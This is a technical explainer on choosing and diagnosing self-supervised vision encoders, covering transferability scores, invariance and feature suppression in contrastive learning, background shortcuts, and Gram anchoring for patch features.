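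All of these networks were supervised, so the study doesn't show which score is best for self-supervised ones. It recommends averaging over many set-ups, but even then the best score depended on the setting. Later work has mostly extended the criticism. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) also found the scores sensitive to the set-up. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, argue that the standard benchmarks contain unrealistic sets of models whose ranking hardly changes between datasets. A rule that ignores the target data can then beat the sophisticated scores, much as choosing the models with the best record did on the medical scans.

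Small samples also make transferability scores unstable. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, tested seven scores on 13 ResNet-18s, one pretrained on ImageNet and the others on medical images. They computed the scores on random subsets of each target dataset, drawing five subsets of each size. With 5% of a breast-ultrasound set, about 27 images, LogME ranked the network pretrained on blood cells first in four draws and last in the fifth, while LEEP ranked it last in all five. N-LEEP sometimes gave no value because there were too few images to fit its Gaussians. The scores agreed poorly with fine-tuning results even when computed on all the training images.

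The low correlations are partly due to the fine-tuned rankings. The blood-cell network ranked third, sixth or tenth after fine-tuning, depending on the sample of ultrasound images. On another target, every network reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, so the ranking reflected differences too small to matter. A low correlation on that target doesn't mean that choosing a model by its score would have led to a bad choice.

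### Models that gain most from fine-tuning

All these scores are computed from the features before fine-tuning, but most tests judge them by how well they predict accuracy after it, a limit that You et al. acknowledge. This is a serious problem for self-supervised models because MAE gains far more from fine-tuning than DINO does. A score based on how linearly separable the features are will tend to rank DINO first, even on a task where MAE would be more accurate after fine-tuning.

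This probably affects some scores more than others. Suppose class A has feature values of −2 and +2 in equal numbers and class B is always near 0. Both classes average 0, so the H-score is 0, and LogME's linear model can't use the feature either. N-LEEP can find three clusters, each with only one class, and give a nearly perfect score. It may therefore be fairer to masked models, whose features often contain class information that a linear classifier can't reach. Nobody seems to have tested whether it is, and N-LEEP's clustering gave it no advantage on the medical scans.

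Supervised models show the same mismatch as masked ones. When Nguyen and colleagues ranked nine supervised ImageNet networks for CIFAR-100, LEEP predicted accuracy well if they retrained only the last layer. After full fine-tuning, LEEP, the H-score and ImageNet accuracy all predicted it poorly. Kaichao You and colleagues argue, in partial defence of such scores, that more elaborate fine-tuning methods rarely change which of two models is better. Their argument covers variants of full fine-tuning, but not the step from frozen features to fine-tuned ones.

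Short fine-tuning trials seem to predict the final ranking of models better when they use fewer images than when they stop early. When Li and colleagues stopped fine-tuning 16 ResNet-50s after one or five passes over the target data, the resulting rankings agreed with the final ones at only 0.22 and 0.37, below the converged linear probe. Marks and colleagues got good predictions from runs on 10% of ImageNet's labels, which used fewer images but ran to the end of their schedule. A truncated run partly measures how fast a model learns at the start, which probably explains the difference.

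### Shortlist, score, then train

1. Decide how the final model will use the encoder. If it will stay frozen, skip the scores and train the actual head on each candidate's saved features, which costs little more.

2. Otherwise, list the models that have done well on similar tasks, and include both joint-embedding and masked models. Leave out any that are too large to deploy.

3. Save normalised class-token and patch features for every candidate, as for a linear probe. Normalising matters here too, since LogME, unlike the H-score, changes when one feature is rescaled. Compute N-LEEP, LogME and a converged linear probe. Use the H-score only with shrinkage, or with many more images than features.

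4. Repeat the scoring on several random subsets with the same class proportions. Drop a candidate only if it does badly on nearly all of them and by more than one score. If the rankings change completely between subsets, there are too few labels for scoring, and the record on similar tasks is the better guide.

5. Keep about three models, and make sure that one is masked even if its scores are mediocre. On seven of the medical segmentation tasks, extracting features from all 23 candidates and fine-tuning three took 258 hours of computation, compared with 1,820 hours for fine-tuning all of them.

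6. Fine-tune the shortlist to convergence, on a subset of the labels if necessary, with a few learning rates and at least two random seeds. Judge the results on held-out images by the measure that matters in use. Claßen and colleagues saw one network move between second and eleventh place when they switched between accuracy and AUROC.

7. If the gap between the top two is smaller than the gap between seeds, take the cheaper model. If a model with mediocre scores wins clearly, the scores are misleading for this target, and it makes sense to fine-tune a few of the candidates that they eliminated.

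## Finding out why transfer is poor

A low score on a target task can mean that the encoder has lost the information the task needs, or that it holds the information in a form the head can't use. One way to find out which is to train a probe on the property the task depends on, such as the colour of a fruit or the direction an object faces. If the probe works, the fault probably lies in the head, the choice of layer or the adaptation, as with linear-head bias or features that fine-tuning has distorted. If it fails on every layer, the cause is probably in the pretraining. One such cause is dimensional collapse, which a low effective rank can reveal, but an encoder can also lose what a task needs while its rank stays high.

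### Invariance to something the task needs

Joint-embedding objectives tend to make an encoder discard the properties that the augmentations change. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this for rotation in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. They pretrained ResNet-50 encoders with MoCo on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, then trained one linear probe to classify the object and another to classify the photograph's rotation (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). Adding random rotation to the pretraining augmentations lowered rotation accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing gives 25%, and object accuracy from 81.0% to 79.4%.

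One of their results doesn't fit the simple explanation. When they turned both views by the same angle, the loss no longer rewarded the encoder for ignoring rotation, yet rotation accuracy recovered only to 45.5%. *Feature Dropout* (2022) raises a related doubt by noting that engineers who wanted an encoder to ignore colour completely could convert every image to grey, but rarely do, because many tasks still need colour. The list of augmentations therefore suggests what an encoder may have lost, but confirming it takes a measurement.

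Ericsson and Gouk (2021) made that measurement in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* by altering 1,000 ImageNet photographs and computing the cosine similarity between the representations of each original and its altered copy. A similarity near 1 means that the encoder is nearly invariant to the alteration. They compared three ResNet-50 encoders pretrained with MoCo v2, one with the default augmentations, one with only crops and flips, and one with only colour changes and blur. When the hue changed, the similarity was 0.93 for the default encoder, 0.42 for crops and flips, and 0.99 for colour and blur. For rotation, which was not used in training any of the three, the similarities were 0.45, 0.70 and 0.09, in the same order. Training an encoder to be invariant to some alterations evidently makes it more invariant to related ones too.

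It also carries over to real photographs, though not always as expected. When a spotlight moved around an object, the output of the encoder trained on crops and flips changed less than that of the encoder trained on colour and blur (similarities of 0.90 and 0.79). Moving the light hides different parts of the object, which may resemble cropping. It is therefore better to run this test on pairs of real images that differ in the property of interest, if available.

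The next table shows how the same encoders did on new tasks with a linear readout. The first two rows give accuracy and the others give $R^2$. The last two columns are for the concatenated features of several encoders.

| Task | Default | Crops and flips | Colour and blur | All three joined | Three default encoders joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object categories (Caltech101) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
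| Flower species | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Facial landmarks (300W) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Facial landmarks (CelebA) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Human pose | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The encoder trained on colour and blur was no better at flowers than an untrained network (0.21), though the lack of crops probably contributed, since it also did badly on Caltech101. It did far better than the default encoder on 300W, where the task is to locate points on a face. An encoder that does well on object categories but badly on tasks about position or colour may therefore have learned the wrong invariance for those tasks.

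Joining the features of encoders with different invariances can also remedy poor transfer when using released models. Ericsson and Gouk recommend this for general use, but it beat three default encoders joined together by an average of only 0.02 across their six tasks, and nearly all of that lead came from 300W. For someone who can pretrain, the simplest option is to drop the augmentation that changes the property.

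Xiao and colleagues keep the augmentation but confine its effect to some of the heads. Their method, LooC, gives each augmentation its own head and one extra view. The extra view for rotation has the same angle as the original view but different colours, and the one for colour has the same colours but a different angle. The rotation head treats views of the same image at other angles as negatives, so the shared encoder has to retain the angle. Another head learns to ignore all the augmentations, as usual. When rotation was one of the augmentations, LooC reached 65.2% on the rotation task and 80.2% on objects. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies a similar scheme to music recordings.

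On iNaturalist species, the version of LooC that joins the features of all heads scored 45.9%, against 36.2% for plain MoCo. MoCo with the same augmentations and several heads scored 43.4%, so most of the gain came from the extra augmentations and heads. The same choice of invariances can help with one shift and hurt with another. LooC with rotation did better than MoCo on 13 ObjectNet categories, which show objects from unusual angles (34.2% against 29.2%), but worse on corrupted photographs (42.7% against 48.2%).

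Matching crops can also make an encoder insensitive to position and scale. Shen, Cai and colleagues test for this by cutting an image into nine tiles, shuffling them and training a small head to identify which of 1,000 orders it received. With MoCo v3 as the encoder, the head got 69.9% right, which rose to 90.2% after they added their crop-position task to pretraining. But the error in estimating indoor depth only fell from 0.601 to 0.599 metres. Fixing the property that a diagnostic test measures therefore doesn't guarantee a better score on the task that prompted the test.

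### An easy feature that satisfies the loss

A contrastive encoder can also fail to learn a property that no augmentation changes, a problem called feature suppression. The loss only requires the encoder to distinguish the images in a batch. If a simple feature is enough for that, the loss does little to make the encoder learn anything else.

*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) shows that a contrastive model can fail to learn a picture's content when an easier feature is enough to match the views. The experiment added channels to each image that held a random number in binary. The augmentations didn't change these channels, so both views of an image had the same number. A few bits made SimCLR's features for the picture itself nearly useless. With 10 bits and a batch of 1,024 images, on average only one other image has the same number, so the number alone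 is almost enough to match the views. Larger batches, a queue of negatives and other contrastive losses didn't prevent the damage. BYOL, which uses no negatives, also did worse in a preliminary test. A variational autoencoder was hardly affected, probably because it still had to reconstruct the picture.

In another experiment, they placed two handwritten digits on one canvas, a small one of 20 × 20 pixels and another of varying size. They pretrained a ResNet-18 with only random crops as augmentation and tested how well a linear probe could read the small digit on its own. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent.

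| Width of the other digit, in pixels | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

SimCLR classified the larger digit with at least 97% accuracy throughout. Having several objects in an image was harmless when they were the same size, and SimCLR still scored about 99% with eight equal digits on the canvas. A practical equivalent might be a small lesion in a scan that also shows a large organ, or a defect next to a printed serial number. The digit images are artificial, as Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge, so they don't show how often real data cause the same failure.

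Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that training longer or optimising better can't be relied on to solve the problem. With very many negatives, the InfoNCE loss becomes, apart from a constant,

$$L = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

The first term rewards alignment and the second rewards uniformity over the sphere. Suppose every image has a colour and a shape that are independent of each other and each evenly distributed over such a sphere. An encoder that outputs only the colour then reaches the minimum loss, and so does one that outputs only the shape. Evenly distributed features are a strong idealisation, but experiments gave similar results. Among 33 SimCLR encoders trained on images with ten possible colours, ten shapes and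 ten textures, those with a lower contrastive loss were better at colour and worse at shape and texture.

The temperature affects which features the encoder learns. Robinson and colleagues found that a high temperature favoured colour and a low one favoured shape and texture. This agrees with the table above, where the lower temperature preserved the small digit for longer. A low temperature emphasises hard negatives. If the encoder relies on colour, these are mostly images with the same colour as the original, so colour doesn't help to tell them apart. But the encoder then has a reason to discard colour, so lowering the temperature only preserves some features at the expense of others.

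Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the matching task harder without holding any particular feature constant. It lowers the similarity of the true pair by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and raises that of every negative by the same amount:

$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

where $s^+$ is the similarity to the partner and $s_i^-$ the similarity to negative $i$. This has the same effect as shifting the vectors in the direction that makes them hardest to match. For a partner at 0.9, negatives at 0.1 and 0.3, and a temperature of 0.1, the ordinary loss is about 0.003. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is about 0.021, so a pair that the encoder already matches easily still contributes to training. The method averages this loss with the ordinary one.

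The method improved colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On the 100-category subset of ImageNet, accuracy with MoCo v2 rose modestly, from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, $R^2$ for a measure of how much air patients can breathe out rose from 0.566 to 0.615. For a graded score of one type of emphysema, the method gave no clear benefit, with accuracy between 54.9% and 56.3% depending on $\varepsilon$, against 55.7% without it.

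One way to test for suppression in an existing encoder is to probe it for both the wanted property and the suspected shortcut, such as the scanner, the hospital or a watermark. If the shortcut is easy to read out and the property is missing, the result is consistent with suppression but doesn't prove it. A stronger test is to repeat a short pretraining run with the shortcut cropped out, blurred or randomised in each view. If the wanted property then appears, the shortcut was suppressing it.

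The remedy for suppression is to add an augmentation that disrupts the easy feature, as colour distortion does for SimCLR, while the remedy for a wrong invariance is to weaken or remove an augmentation. Checking first whether the augmentations change the missing property helps in choosing between these remedies.

### Capacity spent on pixel detail

Pixel reconstruction is less prone to suppression because the encoder has to represent everything that affects the pixels. This can also use up capacity on variation the task doesn't need. Ivezić and colleagues say the wasted capacity goes to fine, high-frequency detail. But in photographs, the directions of greatest pixel variance are mostly broad changes in brightness and colour, and a pixel loss prioritises these, as the pixel-variance experiment implied. Fine detail may be more of a problem in ultrasound, where speckle covers the whole frame.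 It helps to find out which kind of variation fills the features before trying to remove it.

One test extends Ericsson and Gouk's measurement by using pairs of images that show the same thing with different noise. These can be neighbouring ultrasound frames or two copies of one image with noise added separately. The test compares the similarity of their representations with that of images of different subjects. If changing the noise alters the representation about as much as changing the subject, the encoder is representing the noise. For a broad nuisance such as lighting, the pairs should differ only in lighting.

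A second test is whether the patches of one structure have similar features. Ivezić and colleagues picked three points inside the liver in each ultrasound frame and computed the cosine similarity of every other patch to each point. They used this similarity to predict whether the patch belonged to the liver, and averaged the resulting AUROCs. The test needs outlines of the structure for a few dozen images, but no training. They used it to compare I-JEPA with DINOv3, and it would work equally well for MAE.

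Attention maps are less reliable for finding out why transfer is poor. A radiologist judged MAE's attention maps on ultrasound images to be diffuse and of little clinical relevance, but those maps used the class token, which MAE's loss doesn't train directly. It makes sense to try an attentive probe and features from a middle layer before blaming the objective.

If checkpoints are available, probing several of them can help show whether to train for longer. Probe accuracy that keeps rising after the reconstruction error has levelled off suggests that the encoder is still learning the weaker, more useful directions, so longer training should help. If accuracy has levelled off too, the more promising changes are a deeper decoder, larger masked blocks, contrastive tuning or latent targets.

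### Backgrounds that identify the image

Matching views can also teach an encoder to rely on the background. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (Qiang, Wang et al., 2025) explains this by treating each batch as a classification task in which every image is its own class. One member of each pair, the anchor $a$, acts as the label, and the network has to recognise it from the other member, $x$. For MAE, the anchor is the full image and $x$ is the masked one. Suppose a batch contains a dog on grass, a cat on a sofa and a horse on a beach. The network can match every pair by the background alone, but it would have to use the animals if all three stood on grass.

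In their causal model, the anchor and an unobserved variable $s$, such as background or style, together produce $x$. The joint distribution in a batch is

$$p(x,a,s) = p(x\mid a,s)\;p(a)\;p(s\mid a)$$

The way $a$ and $s$ combine to form $x$ is the same in every batch, but $p(s\mid a)$ can change from one batch to the next. Qiang and colleagues propose training on batches in which $s$ does not depend on $a$, so that $p(s)$ replaces $p(s\mid a)$. They call the distribution of these batches the post-intervention distribution.

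Their main theorem states that a model $f$ that is optimal on such batches also has the lowest worst-case loss over all possible links between $a$ and $s$:

$$f^\star = \arg\min_f\ \max_e\ \mathbb{E}_{p^e(x,a)}\big[-\log p_f(a\mid x)\big]$$

where $e$ runs over the environments, each with its own link. The proof has two steps. The first shows that the model trained without a link is never worse than guessing. In any environment, its loss equals that of guessing minus an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. The second step assumes that the environments are diverse enough that any model trained with a link does worse than guessing in at least one of them.

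For example, suppose there are two candidate anchors, and the background points to the right one 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time elsewhere. In the new environment, a model that relies on the background with 90% confidence has a loss of 2.08, while a model that ignores it does no worse than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.69.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that both $a$ and $s$ can be recovered from $x$ apart from noise. If so, an encoder could in principle extract the anchor's content and ignore the background even without special batches. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that ordinary training has difficulty finding that solution. The theorem also concerns matching views and does not bound the error of a later classifier under shift.

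The algorithm builds approximately link-free batches in three steps:

1. Train a model similar to a variational autoencoder to estimate $s$ for every pair.
2. Compute a propensity score for each pair, a list of the probabilities that its $s$ belongs with each anchor in the dataset. By Bayes' rule, these are $p(a_j\mid s) = p(s\mid a_j)/\sum_i p(s\mid a_i)$ when all anchors are equally likely.
3. Pick one pair at random and fill the batch with the pairs whose scores are closest to its own. The rest of the pretraining stays the same.

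If the scores match exactly, the batch behaves as if it came from the post-intervention distribution. The paper estimates that the computation for a batch grows with the square of the dataset size, which is a serious obstacle for large datasets. The estimated $s$ also may not be the background. Robinson and colleagues proved that an encoder suppresses features shared by all the images in a comparison. This is the intended effect if the matched batches have the same background, but if the images share a feature the task needs, the method could remove it.

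Matched batches raised linear-probe accuracy on the 100-category subset of ImageNet from 70.2% to 73.3% for SimCLR and from 75.4% to 77.5% for DINO. Starting SimCLR from the autoencoder's weights gave only 68.7%, so the extra network doesn't explain the gain. But matched batches also contain harder negatives, and the experiments don't separate the effect of harder negatives from that of removing spurious links.

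Most of the evidence comes from linear probes, training with few labels, object detection and few-shot classification, which test reuse on new tasks, not robustness to a known shift. In the results with 1% of ImageNet's labels after 200 passes, two rows look swapped. With the method, BYOL appears to fall from 54.8% to 46.5% and MoCo to rise from 43.8% to 57.4%. Swapping the labels on the two results with the method gives each model a gain of about 3 points, in line with the 1,000-pass runs.

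The tests under shift are smaller and appear in the paper's appendix. In Waterbirds, most training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the test set changes those proportions. SimCLR's accuracy on its worst group rose from 19.2% to 24.9%. On ColoredMNIST, where the colour that goes with a digit changes at test time, it rose from 12.7% to 23.5%. Even after these gains, the encoder was wrong about three times in four on both measures.

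To find out whether an existing model has this problem, researchers can collect labelled images that break the usual link, such as dogs indoors, and compare accuracy by group. They can then retrain the head on a set with balanced backgrounds. If the gap closes, the encoder still has the information and balanced labels are enough. If not, more varied pretraining images or augmentations that alter the background are probably simpler to try than resampling the batches.

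### Patch features that get worse during long training

The last cause appears mainly in large models that train for a long time, such as DINOv3, whose segmentation got worse while its classification improved. Siméoni and colleagues traced the decline by mapping one patch's cosine similarity to all the others. The maps were smooth and well localised at 200,000 steps but later became irregular. Over the same period, the patch tokens grew more similar to the class token, so they increasingly represented the whole image instead of their own location.

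An earlier problem with some vision transformers looks similar. A few patches develop very long vectors, and adding extra tokens called registers prevents this. DINOv3 already had registers, and the lengths of its patch vectors stayed stable, so a check for such vectors would have missed the decline.

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, preserves the pattern of similarities among patches from an earlier point in training. Let each row of $X_S$ be the unit-length vector of one patch from the current network, and let $X_G$ hold the same patches' vectors from an earlier copy of the teacher. The extra loss is

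$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2$$

Each entry of the Gram matrix $X_S X_S^\top$ is the cosine similarity of two patches. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the matrix, so the features can keep changing as long as patches that were similar stay similar. The loss can also repair already degraded features, after about a million steps according to *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026).

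In *HERO* (2026), which introduces an encoder for microscope slides, the team used the teacher at 200,000 steps as the anchor and trained for another 20,000 steps with the Gram loss at a weight of 0.1. The anchor processed each large crop at 448 × 448 pixels without colour changes, so its view was cleaner and sharper than the student's.

Gram anchoring doesn't restore every kind of local information. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) separately measured how well a probe could recover appearance from a patch and how well patches matched between views. With an anchor taken from a DINO model, a base-size transformer became much better at matching, but its results on appearance were mixed. A large transformer improved on appearance in its deep layers but not consistently on matching. The Gram loss compares patches only within one view, so it doesn't directly require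 a patch to have the same features when the camera moves.

The decline is easy to monitor during pretraining by doing two things at every checkpoint: recording the average similarity between the class token and the patch tokens, which needs no labels, and running a small segmentation probe alongside the classification probe. If the segmentation score falls while the classification score rises, the options are to use an earlier checkpoint for tasks that depend on location or to resume training with a Gram loss. A released model usually has only one checkpoint, so the practical options are an earlier layer or a different encoder.

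### An order for the tests

Starting with the tests that need little compute can rule out several causes before any new pretraining. Nobody seems to have tested this order as a whole, and one encoder can have several of these problems at once.

1. Check that the target images have the resolution and normalisation that the encoder expects. Then train the same architecture from scratch on the target labels. If it also does badly, the labels or the task may be the problem.

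2. Probe several layers, with class and patch tokens, and add an attentive probe. If one combination works well, use it and stop.

3. If the task is an old one on shifted data, retrain the head on some labelled shifted images. A large improvement points to the head. If a frozen probe works but fine-tuning does worse on the shifted data, start fine-tuning from the trained probe.

4. Compute the effective rank and compare it with that of other runs of the same method. A much lower value suggests dimensional collapse.

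5. Probe for the specific property that the task needs and for the most likely nuisance. Include an encoder from a different family, ideally a reconstruction model if the first is a joint-embedding one. If the other encoder has the property, the images contain it and the first encoder's pretraining is the likely culprit.

6. Look up the augmentations and measure how similar the representations stay when only the missing property changes. High similarity, together with an augmentation that changes the property, points to a wrong invariance. If no augmentation touches the property, suppression is more likely. For a pixel model, run the noise comparison as well.

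7. Compare accuracy across groups in which the background, hospital or camera no longer goes with the label.

8. If only tasks that depend on location do badly, compare checkpoints for a decline in the patch features.

9. Pretrain again only to test the explanation that survives. Use a small encoder and a fraction of the images, change one thing, and repeat the run with another seed. The original failure has to appear in the small baseline run too, or the experiment can't show whether the change fixes it.
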